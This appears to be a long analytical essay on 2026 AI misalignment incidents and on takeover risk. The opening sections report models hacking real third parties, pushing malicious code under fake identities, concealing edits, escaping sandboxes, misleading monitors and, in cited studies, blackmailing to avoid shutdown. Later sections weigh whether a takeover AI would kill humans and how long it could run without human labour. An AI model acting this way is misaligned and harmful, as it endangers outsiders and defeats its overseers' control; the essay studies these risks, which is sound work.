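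Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently owned by security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was looking at a replica, and broke into a third party's system, but stopped once it realised its mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping, and it broke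 into a stranger's machine instead.

Anthropic at first attributed these incidents to honest confusion. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and were willing to risk harm for the task. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from its incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

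The researchers also replayed the incidents from points just before the harmful actions, with small changes, to see what would make the models stop:

| Model | What the researchers inserted | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the outside system was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | about 45% | 0% by the same route |
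| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, immediately before it acted | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

Even after the flat statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. These experiments are limited because each replay began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing the pattern of the preceding text, and because another AI graded most of the results.

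### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

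In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

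AISI thinks that the model deceived people as a by-product of trying to solve the exercise. In some runs, faulty prompts had led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had already seen a model respond to an impossible test by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

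AISI then rebuilt the July scenario as a simulation and varied it. In October it reported that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often argued, on bad grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. Models from other developers showed similar but weaker results.

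This is the most direct evidence of indifference so far, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement stopped the same model. The results may differ because Anthropic's statement described a computer, while AISI's information concerned a person. The model may also have disbelieved what AISI told it, and it would have been right to do so in the replay, though not in July.

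### Recklessness, indifference or a wish for power

A little notation helps to separate recklessness from indifference. Suppose a model gains $g$ by going ahead, thinks there is a probability $p$ that its target is real, and gives the harm to a real target a weight $h$. If it weighs these up consistently, it goes ahead when

$$g > p\,h.$$

A reckless model has too low a $p$ because it hasn't looked for evidence, or has looked only for evidence that suits it. An indifferent model has an $h$ of zero, so changing $p$ doesn't change what it does.

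Mythos 5 doesn't fit either description neatly. It stopped when someone left no room for doubt, so in that setting $h$ was not zero. But at one point it carried on after putting the chance that its target was real at 5%. Few people would fire a gun at a stranger to win a game if they thought there was a 5% chance that it was loaded. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it cut its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where it admitted some possibility of harm and they asked this question, it went back to being certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It seems to have adjusted the belief to fit the action, which the inequality doesn't allow for. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers assured it that its operators would not read the answer.

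A notice refusing permission mostly stopped Opus 4.7, but evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already knew it was. This looks more like respect for rules than concern for the company's users. An AI that obeys rules is much safer than one that doesn't, but its obedience is little evidence of how it would treat people whom no rule protected.

There is less evidence that the models seek power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The July episode at AISI involved concealment, and one agent there left accounts and instructions that later agents used, but these actions all served the exercise. The Hugging Face agents came closest to seeking power when some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these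 might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". But OpenAI describes them as interfering with one another's work, and nothing in its account suggests that they were seeking control for its own sake.

That is less reassuring than it may sound, because the instrumental convergence argument doesn't assume that an AI loves power, only that power would help it reach its goal. The Hugging Face agents sought access, on a small scale, as a means to a trivial end. The argument also predicts that a more capable system would resist shutdown, which these agents did not do, although they may never have had occasion to.

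The evidence therefore mostly supports recklessness. For Mythos 5, it also supports a milder form of indifference, in which the weight the model gives outsiders is so small or unreliable that a few steps of work towards a goal could override it.

All of these models had instructions to hack something. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the objection that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's break-ins would have happened without prompting. The objection is correct, so the incidents are a poor guide to how a model will treat people while it is helping someone with a spreadsheet. Anthropic partly answered it by building simulated tasks in ordinary software and data engineering that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it is supposed to stay. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs,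 and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The models evidently didn't need permission to hack before they tried to escape, although these tasks too were impossible to finish within the rules.

### Whether training improves conduct

In 2025 Anthropic showed that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from these results. According to Anthropic's shorter post on the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test.

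The researchers got good results from training that did not look much like the test. They trained the model to advise users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, so the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. Training on close copies of the test raised test scores but did not improve results on separate audits. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports a related comparison, in which training on examples of good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning written out cut it to 3%.

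If a model that has practised giving honest advice then declines to commit blackmail, it has learned more than a list of forbidden acts. However, an early version of Opus 4.6, a later model than Haiku 4.5, broke into a stranger's machine in January 2026. Either that version had not yet learned this, or what it had learned about fictional engineers did not extend to unfamiliar computers.

Mythos 5 provides more evidence that training matters. Anthropic prepared some exercises with impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls omitting the exercises a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released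 model averaged about 4.1, and an experimental version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8.

Later Claude models have done better. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). The drop is impressive if it carries over to real use. But in September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often in simulation than earlier OpenAI models did.

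Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team cautioned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who had to find the kind of training that generalized, but it makes good scores on known tests less persuasive. Anthropic also got no warning about Mythos 5 from its audits before release.

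### Models that suspect a test

In AISI's replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often wrote that they might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the drop in attacks. The suspicion is becoming more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

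A model that thinks researchers are judging its character has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks it is in a harmless simulation may see no reason to hold back. When Anthropic recreated the hacking incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model wrote, correctly, that the systems, or at least the people, were fake. These percentages could therefore overstate the danger the models pose outside a test, while low attack rates could understate it when a model suspects it is being evaluated.

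Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while acting on the real internet. This claim also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads a model's reasoning and actions afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the steps in the Mythos 5 incident, but about 50% once the researchers had removed the reasoning.

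### What the incidents imply about loss of control

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

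A judgement that relies on models' limited capability has to be reassessed whenever capability grows. By December, OpenAI's newest models could break into the hardest simulated company network that AISI had built. The sandbox results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 give some hope that models' conduct is improving too, but METR argued that nobody could yet rely on conduct alone.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The report defines loss of control as people having no clear path to regaining control, and by that definition its conclusion still held after the summer. OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the security alert, and AISI shut everything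 down within about an hour of its own alert. The conclusion is harder to support under the European Union's looser definition, which covers cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could shut its agents down, but it had not been reliably directing them for some time, and for much of that time the people who could have stopped them did not know what the agents were doing.

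## Whether an indifferent AI would remove humans or leave them alone

Whether an indifferent AI would kill people depends on whether they hinder its goals more than they help, and on how many resources it would need to kill them.

### Reasons to remove people

People could threaten the AI by switching it off or building a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever people built next, or to watch them closely enough to stop them. That is plausible for an AI that has only just gained the upper hand, but a secure superintelligence would face less risk from humans. Paul Christiano, in a reply to the essay, estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one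 in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Soares also points out that living things, including people, contain energy that the AI could harvest in addition to the Sun's, provided that they yielded more than it took to collect them. By a figure he recalled from memory, burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Soares thinks even a small early boost in energy could matter, because the universe is expanding and a slightly faster start would let the AI's probes reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

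Finally, the AI might kill people without aiming to. It might enclose the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze Earth. Christiano thinks it more likely that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, mentions the possibility that an AI's industry would boil the oceans. An AI would have to slow down or work around people to avoid this, and an indifferent one would have no reason to.

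Removing people would also have drawbacks for an AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* discusses an objection by Sharadin (2024), who argues that an AI would have to weigh the drawbacks of disempowering humanity against the benefits, and that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. The paper answers that a sufficiently superior AI would find the task easy, so the drawbacks would be small, and that a goal with no limits in space or time is better served by extreme power. That seems right for a superintelligence with such a goal. A less capable AI would have to consider that it might lose, and that it might still need people.

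### Trade and comparative advantage

A party that is better than another at everything can still gain by trading with it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour, and an accountant, Betty. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she could bill $500 for that time. Betty would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice is $200 better off hiring her. Economists say Betty has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns because she gives up less by doing one than Alice would, even though Alice is faster.

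A superintelligence might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people could, but it might still pay people to maintain them so that it could use its own resources to find primes.

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from an exchange. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* explains that the principle shows who should do which task to maximise total output, but the market wage for that task can still be too low to meet a person's needs.

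Suppose that a person's labour is worth 1 unit a day to the AI, and that the land, energy and materials that keep her alive would yield 5 units a day in the AI's hands. If the AI has to leave her resources alone, it gains by hiring her for anything less than 1 unit. If it can take them, it gains 5 units and loses 1, so it is 4 units a day better off without her. More generally, if her labour is worth $w$, her resources would yield $r$, and seizing them costs $k$ (spread over the days that the AI benefits), the AI gains by taking them when

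$$r - w > k.$$

A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* described people in this position as having a comparative advantage "only in theory".

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He accepts the principle of comparative advantage and works through a standard example in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But the arithmetic depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist. When cars arrived, comparative advantage did not save horses from being sent to glue factories, because a horse's work was not always worth its hay. Nor did it stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land instead of trading with them.

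The economist Noah Smith, who defends the trade argument, says people could keep well-paid jobs in a world of superhuman AI. But he also warns, in a passage quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food.

Salib and Goldstein reply that it depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it will do the work itself and "let humans starve in the dark". But it might have plenty of energy and too few computer chips, which people don't need to survive. The energy that keeps a person alive might then be worth only 0.1 units to the AI, while her labour saves it chip time worth 1 unit, so it would do better to keep her alive. They add that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

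This is a real possibility, but it looks temporary. Making chips takes energy and materials, so an AI that is short of chips has a reason to turn other resources into chip factories, including those people depend on. Soares also expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with a person once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment.

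### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal concerns AIs that could seriously threaten humanity but could not be sure of defeating it cheaply. They describe a game in which a misaligned AI and humanity can each attack the other or ignore it. A human "attack" includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
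| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Current law makes the problem worse because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company gains by replacing a misaligned AI with a better one, and the state would help the company if the AI resisted. Threatening the AI with punishment adds no deterrent, because it already expects people to delete it. A right not to be deleted would not help much either. It would benefit the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI could not trust them to respect it for long. The two sides could sign a peace agreement, but no court would be left to enforce it if either side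 broke it and won.

Courts could enforce small bargains, however. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and the law would protect what it earned. In their model, each exchange gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have got from a successful attack.

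They leave out any preference for sooner rewards over later ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. It can matter more than that. If the AI values each exchange at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is greater than 0.9994. With a $\delta$ of 0.999, the total never passes 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking. The model also treats victory as a single prize of 5,000, whereas an AI that could run an economy by itself would go on producing after it had won.

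Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. But these findings come from conflicts between humans, in which neither side could copy itself to replace the other's workers.

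Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other limits to the proposal. Even with these rights, a side that expects an attack should still attack first. The rights would also let AIs grow rich, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to use that wealth to become more dangerous. And an AI that could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from human labour would have no reason to trade. If the first candidates for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." The proposal could reduce the danger from weaker systems, but it offers little protection against the superintelligence in the full scenario.

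Two sides can also have a reason to avoid war when they have nothing to trade. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more than that. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98% from fighting and humans about 1%. Humans could get at most about 2% in a settlement, but they could live very well on far less than 2% of the solar system.

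### How little it would cost to spare people

Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because there is so much else for it to use. The numbers at least are on their side. The Sun's light spreads out in all directions, and by the time it reaches us it covers a sphere whose radius $d$ is our distance from the Sun, about $1.5\times10^{11}$ metres. Earth blocks a disc of radius $R$, about $6.4\times10^{6}$ metres. Its share of the light is therefore

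$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than half a billionth of the energy. Keeping only human bodies going would cost even less. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

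Yudkowsky's essay is a reply to this argument. Its example is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he will not send it to you for that reason alone, because being able to give the money away doesn't make him want to. An AI that left a gap for Earth would likewise have slightly less for everything it did want.

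Yudkowsky argues against counting on an unambitious AI that would use a few gigawatts and then stop. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that even a lazy AI might build a more energetic one to do its work.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone by itself. But his analogy is about Bernard Arnault giving a stranger $77, whereas the AI would be taking away something people need to live. Arnault presumably cares at least a little whether strangers live, so he would probably pay $77 to avoid running one over. If an AI has even that much concern for people, it matters a great deal that sparing them would take so little of its resources.

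### Whether a slight concern would be enough

In his reply to Soares, Christiano argues that even a very weak preference about people would decide what happened to them, because an AI would gain so little by killing everyone. He guesses that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on the environment, on fictional characters, and on respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and can't think of a plausible kind of AI that we could be confident would not care at all.

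This is consistent with the earlier paperclip example, in which a machine that valued humanity's survival at 500 million paperclips still attacked, because seizing the world meant killing everyone in it. Suppose instead that the machine can seize the world and spare its inhabitants by giving up one paperclip out of a billion. It will then spare them if it values their survival at two paperclips. A slight concern for people would be far too weak to prevent a takeover, but it could be enough to keep them alive afterwards.

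The argument is weaker for an AI that values every extra star as much as the first. A billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy, and it would give that up only if it valued humanity more than whatever it could do with a galaxy. Christiano's comparison with human spending works best if the AI, like us, wants several things and cares less about each addition to what it already has.

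Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. But he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". It might then replace us with an altered copy that it preferred, which he would count as killing us. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

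An AI's slight preference about people could also be bad for them. Christiano himself wrote that an AI might want people to survive or want them to die, and that either preference would matter more to it than the resources at stake. An AI might dislike humans, or it might want to turn this planet in particular into a data centre. Training makes people very salient to an AI, which gives it more chances to form good or bad preferences about them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought a half-successful attempt to make an AI care about humans would usually produce crude simulated people who constantly praised the AI's work.

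The 2026 incidents suggest that present models have some concern for outsiders, but that it is small and unreliable. A small amount of concern might be enough if sparing people took almost no effort or resources, but its unreliability would still be dangerous. An AI that persuaded itself, as Mythos 5 did, that the people in its way were not real could kill them despite its concern.

### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

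Greenblatt gives numerical estimates of what would happen to the people now alive if misaligned AIs seized practically all power. He counts drastically changing someone without their informed consent as killing them, and he counts it as extinction if everyone is dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industry | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
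| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. That estimate covers both the AIs' own concern for people and rewards from others. For example, the AIs might meet aliens who would reward them for having spared us. More exotically, distant civilisations that can never communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices, an idea Soares calls "mumbojumbo".

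He puts the chance that a small motive to spare humans would exist but fail at roughly 20%. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or competing too hard with one another to slow down. They might also never act on the motive, as human organisations rarely act on their very smallest priorities. Even a motive that worked could leave people in a shelter while the oceans boiled outside, since that would take fewer resources than preserving the planet.

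The estimates depend heavily on that 85%. The same commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. With that figure and Greenblatt's other assumptions, industry would kill most people in roughly 90% of takeovers. Greenblatt has also lowered his own estimate of the chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, from 50% in an earlier comment under Soares's essay to about 20%. His estimates show how the considerations fit together, but nobody has evidence that could establish the right value for any of the inputs.

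Greenblatt and Christiano both think that conflict could kill a great many people even if the AIs would rather spare them. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a struggle between powerful AIs. Expanding a few days sooner gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins. A weak AI might also kill people, or threaten to, because it had no other way to ensure victory. Soares expects less conflict because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

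Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that an AI takeover would kill only some of humanity. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%. By his estimates, an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. His point about resistance is strong if the AI wins narrowly, but weaker if the AI is so far ahead that it could contain eight billion angry people with a trillionth of its resources, as Christiano supposes.

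### Survival without control

Most of the reasons an AI might have for sparing people don't extend to letting them govern themselves. Greenblatt's more optimistic estimates are all for cases where humanity has already lost power. He thinks that loss would probably make the future much worse, even if nobody died. Soares doesn't rule out that humanity would get "a small future", perhaps in a computer built from an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He says he has given this possibility little thought because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

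One commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If survivors are likely, the commenter argued, it is misleading to warn that everyone will almost certainly die, even if the warning gets people to take AI risk seriously. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses "doom" for both outcomes, but Soares replied that he does expect literal death.

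Salib and Goldstein's proposal is the only one discussed here that would leave people with real power, because it depends on both sides having something to lose. People who survived only because sparing them took few resources, or because an AI was slightly fond of them, would have no way to resist if that changed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* therefore treats loss of control over the future as a danger to survival too.

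## When an AI could manage without human labour

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon stop running. It needs chips, electricity and cooling, and people supply all of them. They run the power stations, replace failed parts, mine the raw materials and drive the lorries.

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, considers an AI's need for human labour one of the main obstacles to the scenario. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he says an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on without human support. The last requirement applies even to an AI indifferent to its own survival, because Vermeer thinks killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

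### What an AI depends on

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a *self-sufficient* AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The definition covers the AI systems and their chips, power plants, factories and robots.

Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to constantly repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would need substitutes for materials that ran short, and protection from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

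In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss how many people an AI would need at present. Cotra guesses tens of millions. Lee doesn't dispute this, and points out that the jobs are scattered. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and someone else has to climb telephone poles to replace cables. Nobody has done a proper count, though Cotra would like to see one.

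Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan, he says, know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because automating it is profitable. She also expects AIs to become better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

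This dependence protects people only if the AI recognises it, and the models in the 2026 incidents readily talked themselves into convenient beliefs. It also doesn't prevent a takeover. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still depending on humans for physical work, and could manipulate or force some people into building whatever the AIs lacked. Lee hopes nobody would put up with such an arrangement, but agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people did.

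An AI's dependence on human labour may be temporary, and the AI might only have to behave well until companies automate the work themselves. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

### How long the existing chips would last

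If people disappeared, an AI would not need new chips immediately, because it would still have its existing ones. Failure records from large data centres give a rough idea of how long those chips might last.

Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each interruption represents one failed GPU, the yearly failure rate is

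$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}000}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx 0.09.$$

If 9% of the remaining GPUs failed each year and nobody replaced them, the share left after ten years would be

$$(1-0.09)^{10}\approx 0.39.$$

The count of 148 faults used here may be wrong. The report lists them as 30.1% of 419 unexpected interruptions, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the individual counts add up to 419. If the count is wrong instead, the yearly rate is about 8%.

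Meta counted interruptions rather than dead chips, which matters more because a GPU may work again after a restart and one bad machine can cause several interruptions. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors in a later Meta training run to seven machines.

That later run used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server had eight GPUs, the same two kinds of fault affected about 3% of GPUs a year. Including another category of hardware fault, which only partly involved GPUs, raises this to about 5%. Other operators have had much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

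| Source of the failure rate | Failures per year | Share left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3% | 74% |
| Llama 3 report | 9% | 39% |
| IBM, at 2% a month | 22% | 9% |
| IBM, at 5% a month | 46% | 0.2% |

These calculations treat every fault as permanent, which is too pessimistic. They also assume that the failure rate of chips stays constant as they age, which may be too optimistic. IBM's figures may include parts other than GPUs. The 39% is therefore an illustration, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

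An AI might manage for years with fewer chips. To run as many copies on 39% of them, it would have to become about 2.6 times as efficient. Cotra suggests that AIs could at first multiply by compressing themselves into smaller models. Chips can also stay useful for a long time. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a language model with 70 billion parameters running on 128 second-hand GPUs of a type introduced in 2017. However, their carbon footprint for generating the same amount of text was up to about 41 times that of newer hardware, because they used much more electricity.

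Electricity would probably fail first. The calculation assumes that something keeps the power stations, cooling and networks working for ten years, and today's automation is far from able to do that. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, but the software that handled the other faults could not repair a broken GPU or install a new one.

An AI able to maintain its power supply might therefore have about a decade to learn to make chips. That would be enough if Cotra is right about how quickly AIs could learn the work. If restarting the factories took twenty years and GPUs failed at Meta's rate of 9% a year, only 15% of them would be left.

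### Desk work and physical work in 2026

AI has improved very quickly at work that people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index tests it on real freelance projects in fields such as software, architecture and video animation. According to Epoch AI, the 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. To pass, an agent must complete a whole project to the standard expected of a paid professional.

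The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, and notes that the newer models had better supporting software. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier.

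Even a perfect score would not show that AI could take over every desk job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what needs doing and deal with the consequences months later. The index also contains no physical work, so an agent could pass every project and still be unable to replace a pump.

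Physical automation is growing more steadily. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that the number of industrial robots rose by 9% in 2025, to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. If the total keeps growing by 9% a year, it will double in about eight years. Most industrial robots are stationary arms that repeat a limited set of movements, so even ten million of them could not look after a power grid.

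A self-sufficient AI would probably need more versatile machines. Cotra believes manufacturers already produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but she and Lee agree the robots aren't very useful yet. Lee blames their bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

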